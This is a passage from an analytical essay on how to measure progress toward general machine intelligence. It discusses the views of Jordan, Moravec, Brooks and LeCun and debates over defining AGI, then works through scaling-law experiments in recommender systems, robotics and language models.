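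Jordan (2025), in *A Collectivist, Economic Perspective on AI*, has a better argument for insufficiency, which is that some problems come from what people choose to hide. Suppose a shop tests products before stocking them, and 5% of worthless products pass by luck. A product that passes earns its supplier $100,000, and entering the test costs $2,000. A supplier who knows that a product is worthless still expects to gain 0.05 × $100,000 − $2,000 = $3,000 by entering it, so suppliers will enter many worthless products. If the shop raises the entry cost to $5,000, the expected gain falls to zero and the supplier has no reason to try. Jordan points out that this uncertainty, unlike statistical uncertainty, doesn't tend to go away as the sample grows. A more accurate test would help the shop, but the shop's terms determine which products suppliers submit. The argument shows that better prediction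 alone may not be enough, but not that general intelligence would be useless here, since an artificial economist could design those terms too.

By this standard, recommenders are only a start. Jordan calls them limited because no money changes hands and their designers have little need to think about incentives. For example, an app that recommends routes to the airport helps when few drivers use it, but when most do, it sends them all down the same street. He would let drivers in a hurry pay for the faster route. His preferred working example is United Masters, a company on whose board he sits. It connects musicians with listeners and with brands that want music, and pays the musician when a brand uses a song. More than 1.5 million musicians have signed up, but that figure doesn't show how many make a living from it.

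He also applies this view to language models. He thinks that someone who talks to a language model is indirectly dealing with the vast number of people whose writing it learned from, so comparing the model to a culture is as valid as comparing it to a person. *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* similarly groups these models with writing, print and internet search as ways for people to use what others have found out. *How AI Fails Us*, which Jordan co-wrote with Siddarth, Acemoglu and others, criticizes the dominant vision of AI for treating intelligence as autonomous rather than social. In the abstract of an Oxford talk, Jordan (2026) places intelligence as much in the overall system as in the individual agents. These are good descriptions of where a model's abilities come from, but they don't imply a limit on those abilities, since cultures also prove theorems and design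 aircraft.

One objection to Jordan's measure is that usefulness at scale is weak evidence of what the methods could yet do. Amazon's book recommendations, which won him over, worked in the late 1990s mostly by counting which items the same customers had bought, and needed no neural network. A simple method can be very valuable if it does a well-chosen job for enough customers, and a much more powerful method may be worth little until someone builds a product around it.

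Around 2020, Jordan said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that a computer could fake a conversation by reworking old sentences but would not deeply understand language. By 2025 he described language models' output as strikingly fluent, though he still called their personhood an illusion. He may be right that fluency isn't understanding, but he could not have predicted from Amazon or Uber, two of the breakthroughs he named in 2020, how quickly the fluency would come.

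Jordan can reply that he isn't trying to measure how far the methods will go. He said on the podcast that the goal should not be intelligence, and compared the field to the early days of chemical engineering, when some factories worked and others exploded. In late September 2026 he told Cerf (2026), in *Michael I. Jordan on AI*, that "superintelligence" is a science-fiction term that does harm when it dominates public debate. This is a reasonable view about what researchers should work on, but someone who accepts it may still want to know what neural networks will be able to do in ten years, and recommenders are a weak guide to that.

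Recommenders are weak partly because people are unpredictable. Jordan told the podcast that no dataset would ever let him predict his interviewer's next question. Suppose members click on one in ten posts of a certain type, and nothing in the log distinguishes the posts they will click on from the rest. The best possible prediction is 0.1 every time, which gives an average log loss of −[0.1 ln 0.1 + 0.9 ln 0.9], or about 0.33. No learning method can do better with that log, so a recommender that stops improving may have reached the limit of its data, even though the same method could still improve a lot on other problems.

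### Robots and Moravec's paradox

The roboticist Hans Moravec noticed in *Mind Children* (1988) that computers could fairly easily match adults on intelligence tests or at checkers, while engineers found it difficult or impossible to give them the perception and mobility of a one-year-old. This became known as Moravec's paradox. He explained that animals have been perceiving and moving for hundreds of millions of years, and natural selection has refined the brain's machinery for it so thoroughly that people use it without noticing. Abstract reasoning, by his account, is perhaps less than 100,000 years old. It feels hard because people are new to it and bad at it, so a machine doesn't have to be very good to compete.

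The best reason for using robots as the measure comes from Moravec. If he is right, a robot that could clear a table in a stranger's kitchen would be better evidence of progress than a program that excels at mathematics, because clearing the table depends on the older and larger part of intelligence.

But Moravec's explanation was about programs that people wrote by hand. Nobody can write down the rules for recognising a face, because the brain does it unconsciously, but a neural network can learn to do it from labelled photographs. Recognising objects by sight is an extremely old skill, yet it was one of the first successes of deep learning, well before language models could write a decent paragraph. Only Moravec's point about starting knowledge still applies to learning systems. A robot has to get from data the equivalent of what a child inherits from a long evolution.

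The paradox also depends on which examples people pick. Nobody remarks on tasks that are easy for both people and computers, such as adding two small numbers, or hard for both, such as predicting next year's share prices. To test the paradox properly, someone would have to list tasks in advance and compare how hard each is for people and for machines. Until then, it is a useful reason not to judge how hard a task is for machines by how hard it feels to people, but it shouldn't be treated as a law that predicts which tasks machines will master last.

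Brooks turned a similar observation into a research programme. In "Elephants Don't Play Chess" (1990), he argued that it is unfair to say elephants have no intelligence worth studying just because they don't play chess. He thought an intelligent system's representations had to be grounded in the physical world through sensors and movement. His robots had no central plan or detailed internal map. One called Herbert wandered around MIT offices collecting empty drink cans, using simple behaviours that each reacted directly to its sensor readings.

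Brooks supported this with a timeline in which insects appeared about 450 million years ago and humans in roughly their present form about 2.5 million years ago. He concluded that language and reasoning must be fairly simple once a creature can move around and react to its surroundings, because they evolved in so little time. The inference is weak, since evolution isn't directed towards reasoning, and a trait can arrive late because selection didn't favour it earlier. The order he expected has also turned out wrong for machines. Language models write working software and solve hard mathematical problems without ever having moved anything. Brooks's defenders can say that the models' grounding comes from the people who wrote the text, which fits Jordan's description of the models as collective artifacts. On that view someone must still have a body, but it need not be the machine, at least for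 programming and mathematics.

His more recent argument, about touch, is much harder to dismiss. In "Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity" (2025), Brooks criticises companies that hope to teach humanoid robots to use their hands by showing them videos of people at work. A human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors, and video doesn't record what they sense. He describes experiments in which a person with numbed fingertips took several times as long to pick up and light a match, although she could see normally. Speech and image recognition advanced rapidly after engineers had spent decades learning how to record sound and pictures, but engineers have no comparable experience of recording touch. Brooks has a commercial interest, since he has sold robots for most of his career and his current company makes wheeled ones, but that doesn't weaken his point about the missing data.

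LeCun, who left Meta to found a company called Advanced Machine Intelligence, starts from how people learn physical tasks. He points out that a teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours of practice and a ten-year-old can clear the dinner table without special training. In September 2026, the French outlet Alliancy reported him as saying that language models are "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence. He argues that text leaves out most of what people learn about the world. In his talks, he estimates that a four-year-old has been awake for 16,000 hours and that the optic nerves carry about two megabytes a second. That comes to about 10¹⁴ bytes (16,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 2 million bytes), roughly as much as all the text used to train a large language model.

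The calculation compares raw quantities, which overstates how much information vision provides, because most of what a child sees in one second is the same as in the second before. Children who are born blind also miss nearly all of those bytes and still grow up with normal intelligence, so that much data can't be necessary for it. LeCun can answer that they still touch things, move and learn the effects of their actions through other senses. Learning from actions is closer to the centre of his case. He wants systems with a "world model", a network that predicts the consequences of possible actions so that the system can choose between them. MuZero planned in this way in board games and Atari games.

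LeCun, often cited as a sceptic about current methods, is sceptical about language models in particular. The world models he proposes are also large neural networks trained by gradient descent, mostly on video. If they succeed, he could be right about language models, and current methods, in the sense used here, would still have reached general intelligence. He also disagrees with Jordan less than their reputations suggest. Jordan said on the podcast that they differ mostly in emphasis, with LeCun stressing prediction and Jordan stressing the decisions that people make with it.

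Robots are hard to use as a measure because weak hardware or scarce data may hold them back. Hardware is the easier of the two to rule out. A person can operate the same robot remotely, seeing and feeling only through its cameras and sensors. If the person can do the task and the trained policy can't, the hardware is good enough and the problem is in the training. In the fleet experiments with T-shirts and phone boxes, people could take control of the arms and correct mistakes, so weak hardware can't explain why policies trained on demonstrations alone succeeded only about a third of the time. If the person also fails at a task, as Brooks would expect when a robot with no sense of touch in its fingertips has to light a match, the result is almost no evidence about machine learning.

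It is harder to tell whether the problem is scarce data or a weak method. LeCun's side can reply that needing so much data is what is wrong with the method, since the teenager doesn't need it. That reply is strong if the goal is a machine that learns like a person, but weaker if the goal is just a robot that works, because a company can buy more robots and collect more data, and a method that learns slowly may still produce one. Researchers can test which explanation is better by giving the same method more data. If performance keeps rising, the problem was a shortage of data.

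A robot's failure to do ordinary housework in homes it has never seen is therefore poor evidence against current methods. But success would be excellent evidence for them, because the robot would have to cope with new objects and recover from its own mistakes.

### General intelligence and its missing finish line

OpenAI's charter sets AGI as the company's mission, and Google DeepMind describes its own work in similar terms. In the Asterisk conversation with Arvind Narayanan, Ajeya Cotra, who forecasts AI progress, says she worries that companies are heading straight for a system that is very general, learns new tasks from few examples and is as robust as a person. She thinks they might get there almost entirely with simulated environments and their own internal use of AI. If that is the aim, how well their systems rank feeds or do laundry would be a poor measure of their progress.

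The main argument for using general intelligence as the measure is that only breadth separates intelligence from stored skill. Developers can prepare a system for any task they know about in advance, as Deep Blue's engineers did for chess, but they can't prepare it for everything. If a system had stored solutions to half of all the tasks people do and could do nothing else, its chance of passing a test of 20 randomly drawn tasks would be 0.5²⁰, or about one in a million. Passing would therefore be more convincing evidence of intelligence than any chess title. But the argument depends on a random draw, and nobody has a list of all the tasks to draw from. If examiners mostly choose exam questions and programming problems because these are easy to mark, a system prepared for 90% of such tasks would pass about 12% of the time.

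Breadth is also different from skill. In *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, Musser contrasts pocket calculators, which are superhuman but narrow, with the first large language models, which were general but barely articulate. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google tells him that AGI arrived with language. Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig had made this claim in 2023, arguing that language models could do things nobody had directly trained them to do. Predicting the next word is a narrow task, but doing it well takes much knowledge about the world, so Agüera y Arcas calls language "AGI-complete", meaning that a system gains a much wider range of abilities by mastering it.

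This is nearly the opposite of Brooks's view, and it suggests that the sharp contrast between narrow and general tasks is partly mistaken. Training on some narrow tasks produces abilities far beyond those tasks, though training on others, like chess, doesn't. The claim applies only to machines because, as Musser points out, people who lose their language through brain damage can still do mathematics and play chess. Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, objects that a truly intelligent system would not need to read the whole internet. He would expect it to be more compact than a person and to learn better from less reading. Agüera y Arcas judges a system by what it can do and Bach by how it learned to do it, so both could be right about the same model.

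The best-known objection to using artificial general intelligence (AGI) as the measure is that nobody knows what would count as reaching it. Musser reports that when OpenAI released its Astra model in September 2026, the company said AGI might have arrived or be imminent. Some older definitions had been met several years before, while Astra still falls short of others. Ben Goertzel, who helped popularise the term, says the model does nothing he couldn't do himself, though it works faster. Companies also have their own reasons to prefer one definition over another. Fletcher and Khan discuss leaked documents in which Microsoft and OpenAI tied AGI to $100 billion in profits from ChatGPT, a threshold that depends on prices and competitors as much as on what the model can do.

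Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor go further in their essay "AGI Is Not a Milestone" (2025), which contrasts AGI with the atomic bomb. The first nuclear test was an unmistakable event that immediately changed what governments could do, but no such event would mark the arrival of AGI. Even a very capable system affects the economy only as businesses find uses for it, change how they work and learn to trust it, which Kapoor and Narayanan expect to take decades. Businesses and governments would therefore learn nothing about what to do next from a company's announcement that it had built AGI. In *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), a keynote to machine learning researchers, Narayanan repeats that nothing companies achieve in the lab will suddenly put everyone out of work. He expects change to be gradual overall, but allows for an exception if AI systems start to improve themselves and cause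 some discontinuity.

Fletcher and Khan describe a test proposed by Ben Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic. An AI agent passes for a given job if an employer, not knowing it is an AI, decides to hire it, and the threshold is half of all jobs, weighted by pay. The test is admirably concrete, but jobs change. Narayanan tells Asterisk that when AI takes over some of the tasks in a job, employers quickly redefine the job around what it can't yet do. Cotra mentions a similar problem with Steve Newman's idea of tracking the share of live software issues on GitHub that AI resolves. Once AI can handle a kind of issue, programmers use it for all of them, leaving only the issues it can't solve. The share could therefore stay flat while the systems got much better. Freezing the list of jobs or issues at some date would fix this, but the score would then describe an outdated labour market.

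Narayanan and Kapoor are convincing about announcements of AGI, but much less so about measuring general ability. Their argument is mostly about economic effects, which depend on far more than a system's abilities. Researchers can test whether a system does more unfamiliar tasks this year than last year, even if no score counts as "general". Goertzel calls the human level an arbitrary point. If he is right, the lack of a clear threshold is a reason to stop asking whether AGI has arrived, but researchers can still measure how far a system's abilities extend.

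It is hard to know which tasks are unfamiliar to a model. Cotra and Narayanan agree that good transfer from games and simulations to messy real work would be strong evidence against Narayanan's view that the outside world limits the speed of progress. But Cotra says there are no good benchmarks for such transfer, because outsiders don't know what the models trained on.

### What success and failure would show

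The table separates ranking from the larger systems Jordan has in mind, because a platform can predict clicks very well and still treat its musicians badly. "Failure" means progress stalls well short of the goal despite serious effort.

| Target task | What success would show | What failure would show | What could cause failure other than the learning method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking items for users | The methods can find patterns in huge logs of behaviour. It would say little about unfamiliar tasks. | Very little, unless another method does better with the same log. | People are unpredictable; the log lacks reactions to items nobody saw; clicks are a poor stand-in for what users value. |
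| Running a market or other infrastructure | The whole system, including its rules and incentives, works for the people in it. The learning method may deserve only part of the credit. | The design doesn't work as a whole. | Participants hide information; prices or contracts reward the wrong behaviour; laws or business models get in the way. |
| Doing housework with a robot in unfamiliar homes | The methods can cope with new objects, physical contact and their own mistakes. It would not show that they can do intellectual work. | The methods need more data than anyone has collected, or can't learn the skill. It counts against the method only if a person can do the job through the same robot and more data doesn't help. | Weak hands, missing touch sensors, breakdowns, too few demonstrations. |
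| Doing most intellectual tasks people can do, including new ones | The methods produce general ability, provided that nobody prepared the system for the test tasks. | The abilities depend on preparation for particular kinds of task, if the failures cluster where training data was thin. | A moving or disputed definition; tests that favour tasks which are easy to mark; lack of access to tools or to the information that a worker would have. |

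## Scaling experiments in recommenders, robots and language models

Researchers use scaling experiments to try to tell whether a system would improve with more of some ingredient, such as training data. A robot that fails at housework may only need more demonstrations, for example, while a recommender that has stopped improving may already have learned all it can from its log. The researchers build several versions of the same kind of system, increasing one ingredient each time, and measure how much each increase helps. They then fit a curve to the results and extend it to sizes nobody has tried yet.

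### How researchers run and fit a scaling experiment

A scaling experiment increases one ingredient, usually the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network), the amount of training data, or the computation used in training. Researchers increase it by a constant factor, such as two or ten, because each doubling tends to help by a similar proportion, whereas each extra thousand examples helps less than the thousand before. They should keep everything else the same and test every system on the same examples, none of which were used in training. One difficulty is that a larger network often needs different training settings, and if nobody adjusts them, the performance curve may flatten for reasons unrelated to size.

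In a power law, multiplying the ingredient by a fixed factor always removes the same fraction of the remaining error. For a score that rises as systems improve, a common version is the offset power law:

P(N) = P0 − a·N^(−b)

Here N is the model size, P(N) is the score at that size, and P0 is the ceiling, which the score approaches but never reaches. The term a·N^(−b) is the gap between the score and the ceiling. The exponent b determines how quickly the gap shrinks as N grows, and a sets its overall size.

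A hypothetical system with a ceiling of 0.60 scores 0.50 with 10 million parameters, and each tenfold increase in size halves the gap to the ceiling, from 0.10 to 0.05, 0.025 and 0.0125. If the gap is written as aN^(−b), where N is the number of parameters, b is about 0.30 and a is about 12.8. Someone who has only the first two scores might instead draw a straight line against the logarithm of size, which adds 0.05 for every tenfold increase.

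| Parameters | Curve with a ceiling of 0.60 | Straight line on log size |
|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 100 million | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| 1 billion | 0.575 | 0.60 |
| 10 billion | 0.5875 | 0.65 |

Both curves pass exactly through the first two scores, so those scores give no reason to prefer either one. Depending on the curve, the forecast is either a system that reaches 0.65 and keeps improving or one that never gets past 0.60. If the best possible score is 1, the straight line can't hold forever, because it reaches 1 at 10¹⁷ parameters and then exceeds it, but it could hold for a long time.

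A third measurement is of limited help because the offset power law has three unknowns, so it fits any three scores that rise by shrinking steps. If measurement noise moved the third score from 0.575 to 0.58, the fitted ceiling would rise to 0.625, and if it moved the score to 0.57, the ceiling would fall to 0.583. The forecast for 10 billion parameters would vary only half as much, from 0.578 to 0.598. Scaling curves are therefore much better for forecasting the score at the next size up than for locating the ceiling.

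### Recommenders at Meta and Netflix

Ardalani and colleagues at Meta found in 2022 that the performance of an older type of recommender followed a power law plus a constant, and that adding parameters stopped helping before adding data did. Most current work builds on another Meta paper, *Actions Speak Louder than Words* (2024), by Zhai, Liao and colleagues. They treated a person's history of actions as a sequence, much as a language model treats a text, and trained a network called HSTU to predict what comes next. Its quality rose predictably with training computation over a wide range, a trend they described with a straight line on a logarithmic scale.

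In *Towards Generalizable and Efficient Large-Scale Generative Recommenders*, Xu, Hsiao and Bhattacharya (2026) of Netflix fitted the offset power law instead. They trained networks of 2 million to 1 billion parameters, not counting the layers that represent and score individual titles, and kept the training data, catalogue and test period fixed. Their metric is mean reciprocal rank, the average of a score that is 1 when the title the viewer goes on to choose is first in the list, 1/2 when it is second and 1/10 when it is tenth.

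The fitted ceiling depended heavily on what the network had to predict. For long-term taste it was 0.311, which still left room for larger networks to improve. For short-term engagement, where recent actions matter most, it was 0.604, and the largest networks were already close to it. For behaviour that depends on timing and availability, such as a rush to watch a new release, it was 1.075.

That last figure is impossible, because a reciprocal rank can't exceed 1. Xu and colleagues attribute the excess to estimation error, which is plausible, but the excess also shows how uncertain a fitted ceiling can be. They report that the offset power law fits better than the straight line on all three tasks and reduces the typical miss by 15% to 62%. But a curve with an extra adjustable number can nearly always get closer to the same points, so this is weaker support than it seems. A better test would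 fit both curves without the largest network and see which one predicts its score better.

Some of the newest work at Meta does without a ceiling. Chen, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Exploiting Feature-invariant Scaling Laws for Efficient A/B Experimentation in Recommendation Systems*, wanted to know whether a change to a recommender would help at full size without paying for the full training run. They fitted the formula

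loss = a·N^b·D^c

where D is the amount of data, and b and c are negative, so the loss keeps falling towards zero. They made more than 40 changes to three families of recommender, trained each version at 10%, 20%, 30%, 40% and 50% of full scale, and extrapolated. If the model and the data shrink together, a half-scale run costs about a quarter as much as a full one, and the five small runs together cost about 55%.

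The formula closely fitted nearly every version, including those made worse by a poor training algorithm, but the curves often crossed. Adding film genres to a recommender built on the language model Llama made it worse when training data was scarce and better at full scale. The same change made a recommender built on the model Qwen worse. With genres added, the formula didn't fit the smallest Qwen model at all. Chen and colleagues suspect that the model was too small to handle the longer input.

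Netflix's ceilings and Meta's lack of one don't necessarily conflict, because the two groups extrapolated over very different distances. Chen and colleagues only had to predict the effect of doubling the model and data. In the invented example, the curve with a ceiling gives 0.559 at 200 million parameters and the straight line gives 0.565, a difference that noise could easily hide. A formula without a ceiling can therefore predict the effect of a doubling very well even when a ceiling exists.

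Engineers can predict how changes will affect a large model without knowing the ceiling on its performance. In *Predictable Scaling*, Wesanekar, Yang and colleagues (2026) used small runs to do this for two of Meta's large ranking models, saving 79% to 88% of the computation. On the simpler model, they correctly ranked all six changes whose effects exceeded the normal variation between runs. On the larger one, a single small run predicted clicks poorly, but extrapolating its learning curve cut the error by more than half.

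### Whether a ceiling belongs to the method or to the users

Netflix's fitted ceiling for long-term taste, a mean reciprocal rank of almost exactly 0.314, could be due to either the viewers or the method. If every viewer picked at random among nine favourite titles, a recommender that knew all nine could only guess their order, so it would score (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/9) ÷ 9, or 0.314. But a weak method could level off at the same score even if viewers were entirely predictable.

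Xu and colleagues treat their ceilings as valid only for the given data, training objective and test. Their other experiments show how much scores can change with the objective and test conditions. Recommenders often save money by computing recommendations in advance, so viewers may have already watched the predicted next title before they see the recommendations. When Xu and colleagues simulated a 48-hour delay, the score for short-term engagement fell by 41%. With this delay, training the network to predict several upcoming titles instead of only the next one raised the scores on all three tasks by 22% to 28%. Without the delay, the same change raised the score for long-term taste by about 20% but lowered the other two.

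The viewers had not become any more predictable, so at least some of what limits a recommender is what its designers train it to predict and how stale its output is. Netflix's overall improvement can't all be attributed to model size either. In a week-long trial covering a million users, the 1-billion-parameter system beat a 2-million-parameter one by 22.5% on long-term taste, but the larger system also had the new training objective and a better way of representing unfamiliar titles.

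Besides trying another learning method on the same log, researchers could add information to the log, such as which family member is watching. If the same method then predicts better, the missing information was limiting it. To measure how inconsistent people are, researchers could ask them to choose from the same list again after they have forgotten their first choice. If people choosing between two films repeat their choice 70% of the time, and everyone is equally consistent, the best possible predictor is right about 82% of the time. A recommender that stops improving at 65% has therefore not reached the limit set by users' inconsistency.

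### Published gains that disappear against a tuned baseline

A more basic problem in academic research on recommenders has been that many reported improvements were not real. In *Are We Really Making Much Progress?* (2019), Ferrari Dacrema, Cremonesi and Jannach examined 18 neural recommenders from leading conferences and could reproduce only seven with reasonable effort. Properly tuned simple methods, such as recommending what similar users liked, beat six of those seven. The seventh beat the simple methods but did not consistently beat a well-tuned linear model.

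In *Diffusion Recommender Models and the Illusion of Progress* (2025), Benigni, Ferrari Dacrema and Jannach tried to reproduce four recommenders from 2023 and 2024 that use diffusion, the technique behind many image generators. Simpler existing models consistently did better.

This can happen without dishonesty. Researchers spend weeks adjusting the settings of their own system, then compare it with an older one run with its default settings. In Chen and colleagues' experiments on MovieLens, a public dataset of film ratings, their standard version of HSTU put the right film in its top ten 35.67% of the time. Adding a new component that takes account of the time between ratings raised this to 36.03%. But just changing the rate of dropout, a routine setting that randomly switches off parts of the network during training, raised it to 35.90%, nearly two-thirds of that gain. A paper that introduced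 a useless component and adjusted dropout at the same time could therefore report a respectable gain.

Weak baselines are less of a problem for a scaling curve, because the curve compares a system with smaller versions of itself. However, outsiders can't rerun the Netflix experiment because they don't have the viewing logs. Anyone can download MovieLens, but it is tiny by commercial standards. Academic work on recommenders is often small in scale, and outsiders often can't check company work, so neither is ideal evidence of where the methods stop improving.

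### Robots need more rooms, not just more demonstrations

A robotics experiment can vary many kinds of data, and the choice matters a great deal. Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, used hand-held grippers to record people pouring water and placing a computer mouse on its mat. They varied the number of places, the number of different bottles or mice, and the number of demonstrations. They tested the robots only with objects or in places missing from the training data, and scored each stage of the task. In total, they recorded more than 40,000 demonstrations and ran more than 15,000 robot trials.

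The gap between the robots' score and a perfect one shrank roughly as a power law as the number of places and objects grew. Scores levelled off at about 50 demonstrations per combination of place and object, whether there were 8, 16 or 32 combinations. With 32 combinations and 50 demonstrations of each, the robots succeeded in about 90% of trials in new places with new objects on four tasks, including folding towels and unplugging a charger.

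Collecting more demonstrations in one kitchen would eventually have stopped helping because they lacked variety, though someone who tried only that might have blamed the learning method. The benefit of a larger model likewise depended on which network was enlarged. A larger network for processing images raised the water-pouring score from 0.66 to 0.90, while a larger network for generating movements made no consistent difference.

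Lin and colleagues predict that a score of 0.99 on the mouse task would require 1,191 combinations of place and object. This assumes that enough variety would eventually lead to a perfect score. They explain that six data points were too few to estimate a ceiling, which is fair, but if the true ceiling were 0.97, no number of combinations would get the robot to 0.99. They also trained a separate policy for each task, so their results are good evidence about pouring water in unfamiliar kitchens but not about learning new kinds of housework.

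Sartor and Thompson (2024) give a broader but rougher picture in *Neural Scaling Laws in Robotics*. They reviewed 327 papers and found that only 13% included any kind of scaling study. Across 131 data-scaling results, the error fell with an average exponent of 0.28. The average was 0.39 for tasks familiar from training and 0.16 for unfamiliar tasks. Based on more exact values of these averages, halving the part of the error that data can remove takes about six times as much data for familiar tasks and nearly 90 times as much for unfamiliar ones.

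These averages rest on thin evidence. The median study covered only a tenfold range of data, and many had just two or three points. Sartor and Thompson fitted a three-parameter curve to any study with at least three points, so many of the close fits were almost guaranteed. Without the poorest fits, the exponent for unfamiliar tasks rises to about 0.22, and halving the error takes about 25 times as much data instead of 90. The direction of the difference is still believable because it matches the common experience that robots do worse outside their training conditions.

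### Newer robot results and who tested them

Since then, developers have tried to get around the shortage of robot data by training first on more plentiful data, such as videos of people. These videos don't include robot commands, so software has to add labels that describe the movements. *LAPT-Scale* (2026) compares several labelling methods while keeping the amount of robot data fixed. With its own method, success on three real tasks rose from 55% without video to 63%, 80% and 85% with 1,000, 3,000 and 5,000 hours of video. With labels based on hand motion, the same amounts of video gave 58%, 75% and 55%. Each figure comes from 60 trials, so the rise from 80% to 85% could easily be luck, but the 20-point fall is harder to attribute to luck. If the fall is real, someone who tested only hand-motion labels would wrongly conclude that video stops being useful after about 3,000 hours.

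*Open-HumanWAM* (2026) reports a similar experiment with videos people recorded from their own point of view. With ten robot demonstrations per task, success in tidy conditions was 34.5% without the videos, 44.2% with 500 hours and 50.1% with 5,000 hours. In conditions that varied at random, going from 500 to 5,000 hours doubled the success rate, but only from 4.1% to 8.3%.

Larger networks can also make up for scarce demonstrations. *ScaleVLA* (2026) starts from networks that already process images and language, and varies their size from 2 billion to 552 billion parameters. With five demonstrations per task, success on one set of simulated tasks rose from 39.4% to 77.4%. More demonstrations still helped with tasks that take many steps. *A Pragmatic VLA Foundation Model* (2026) varied the amount of real-world robot data used in the first stage of training, and reports that success on 25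 tasks across three types of robot rose steadily as the data increased from 3,000 to 20,000 hours.

In all four of these papers, developers tested their own systems. *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations* (Cowling, 2026) reports an outside test on a robot arm made from a few hundred dollars of parts. The task was to put a green ball in a basket and ignore two red ones. One policy, π0.5, is a successor to the π0 network and had already trained on data from many robots. Another, ACT, learned the task almost from scratch.

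With 12 demonstrations, π0.5 succeeded in 16 of 40 attempts and ACT in 1. With 100 demonstrations, ACT succeeded in 37 of 40, while π0.5 had stayed near 70% since 25 demonstrations. That plateau may reflect too little training rather than a limit of π0.5, because Cowling used the same number of training steps for every amount of data, so a policy with 200 demonstrations was trained on each moment about 17 times less often than one with 12. The choice of which parameters to adjust mattered even more, since one way of adapting π0.5 succeeded in 4 of 110 attempts and another in 130 of 200.

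Cowling also tested the same trained policies twice and found that the results differed by 2 successes in 10 on average. A curve with ten trials per point could therefore bend up or down by chance. Many published robot curves use only slightly more trials per point.

The largest claims come from a company, Generalist AI. Its *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction* (2025) describes a model trained on 270,000 hours of real-world manipulation. Networks with 1 billion parameters soon stopped improving, while those with 6 billion or more kept improving with more data, so network size caused the plateau. The company also fitted a power law with no ceiling, and says it can predict how much data it needs to reach a given level of error.

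That power law describes the error in predicting the robot's next movement, not how often the robot finishes the job. Lin and colleagues found that this kind of error often failed to track how well a robot performed in reality, and *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of the field, finds no dependable link between the two yet. But Generalist AI did run real robots in blind comparisons, and more pretraining data led to higher success rates. These results support the claim that scale helps, but not the precision that the fitted law suggests.

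In April 2026 Generalist AI announced GEN-1, trained on half a million hours of data. The company reports average success of 99% on selected tasks, compared with 64% for GEN-0 and 19% for a version without the broad first stage of training. It says that some other tasks it tried did not reach 99%. Each task needed only about an hour of robot data. This is impressive if it holds up elsewhere, but nobody can tell how much of the gain came from scale, because the company changed the data, the computation, the training methods and the software that runs the model at once.

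### What the language model laws add

Scaling laws became famous through language models. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI, 2020) found that the error in predicting the next token fell as a power law in model size, data and computation. Ten times as many parameters or ten times as much data lowered the error by only about 16% to 20%. The paper's simplest formulas implied that the error would go to zero with unlimited resources. That can't be right for text, because even a perfect reader can't know whether the next sentence will begin with "But" or "However".

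Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind (2022), in the paper that introduced the model Chinchilla, added the missing limit. In the notation of Sartor and Thompson, their formula is

L(D, N) = (A/D)^α + (B/N)^β + E

where L is the error, D is the amount of text and N is the number of parameters. The constant E is the error that would remain with unlimited text and an unlimited network. It plays the same part as the ceiling in Netflix's formula, turned upside down because a lower error is better. The formula also shows why increasing only one ingredient disappoints. If N grows while D stays the same, the error can't fall below (A/D)^α + E, and someone who varies only the size of the network will find a plateau that more text would remove.

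Kaplan and colleagues had recommended spending most of any extra computation on larger networks. With the new formula, Hoffmann and colleagues recommended increasing the network and the text in equal proportion. They tested this by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. It outperformed DeepMind's earlier model Gopher, which was four times as large but was trained on much less text, using about the same computation. Few of the robot and recommender forecasts have been tested as clearly at full size.

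The three fields also differ in how they get more data. Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that there were about 300 trillion tokens of usable public text, and that language model developers would exhaust it between 2026 and 2032 if trends continued. Developers can respond by generating text or by using reinforcement learning on problems that a computer can check, but the older scaling laws don't predict how well that will work.

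Recommenders have no such shortage of data. Netflix trains on about 2 trillion behaviour tokens per cycle, more than Chinchilla was trained on, and has to retrain regularly as tastes and the catalogue change. But much of the new data replaces outdated data, and all of it concerns the same narrow kind of choice.

In robotics, Generalist AI said in late 2025 that it was collecting more than 10,000 hours of data a week from robots and from people wearing recording devices. Its half a million hours of data is about 31 times as long as LeCun estimates a four-year-old has been awake. A shortage of data therefore won't necessarily stop progress in robotics permanently, even if robots need far more experience than a child.

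### Why the same curve can lead to different places

In all three fields, multiplying the data or network size by a given factor tends to remove a roughly constant fraction of the error over the range researchers have tested. Each further improvement requires a larger increase in data or network size than the last, and results from small runs predict those of somewhat larger ones fairly well. But almost any process with diminishing returns looks like a power law over a short range. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, changes that hurt performance produced power laws just as reliable as changes that helped, so a power law alone doesn't even show that a design is good.

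The scores also measure different things. Sartor and Thompson conclude that robots improve faster with scale than language models because their exponents are larger, at about 0.28 for data compared with less than 0.10. But the robot exponent is based on how often a robot fails, while the language exponent is based on how poorly a model predicts the next token. Halving one error isn't equivalent to halving the other, so the exponents can't show which field is closer to its goal.

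The three curves have the same shape, but a perfect score would mean something different on each. Netflix's system would predict viewers' choices as well as their behaviour allows, and Lin and colleagues' robot could pour water in any kitchen. Predicting text as well as possible would take the broad knowledge that led Agüera y Arcas to call language "AGI-complete". The language curve is therefore much more relevant to general intelligence than the other two.

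Average error is a poor guide to which skills a language model has. Suppose one token in a thousand is the answer to a hard problem, and a better model raises the probability of the right answer from 1% to 90%. The error on that token falls by ln 90, or 4.5, so the average error falls by only 0.0045. If the average error is around 2, this would barely show on a scaling curve, even though the model has gone from almost never solving such problems to usually solving them. To forecast such gains, researchers have to measure abilities directly, for example with indices that combine many benchmarks.

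## Experiments on whether learning one domain helps in another

In a transfer experiment, researchers train a system on one domain and test it on another, whereas scaling experiments test a system on the same kind of task it trained on. Transfer experiments are the most direct check on whether narrow successes add up to general ability. If a language model practises only mathematics and also gets better at programming and medical questions, the tasks share something that training can improve. If only its mathematics improves, the critics of the first-step fallacy have a stronger case.

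### How a transfer experiment works

Researchers copy a trained model, train the copy on domain A, and test both models on domain B, with the original as the control. If everything else stays the same and the training data contains nothing from B, the difference between their scores is the effect of training on A.

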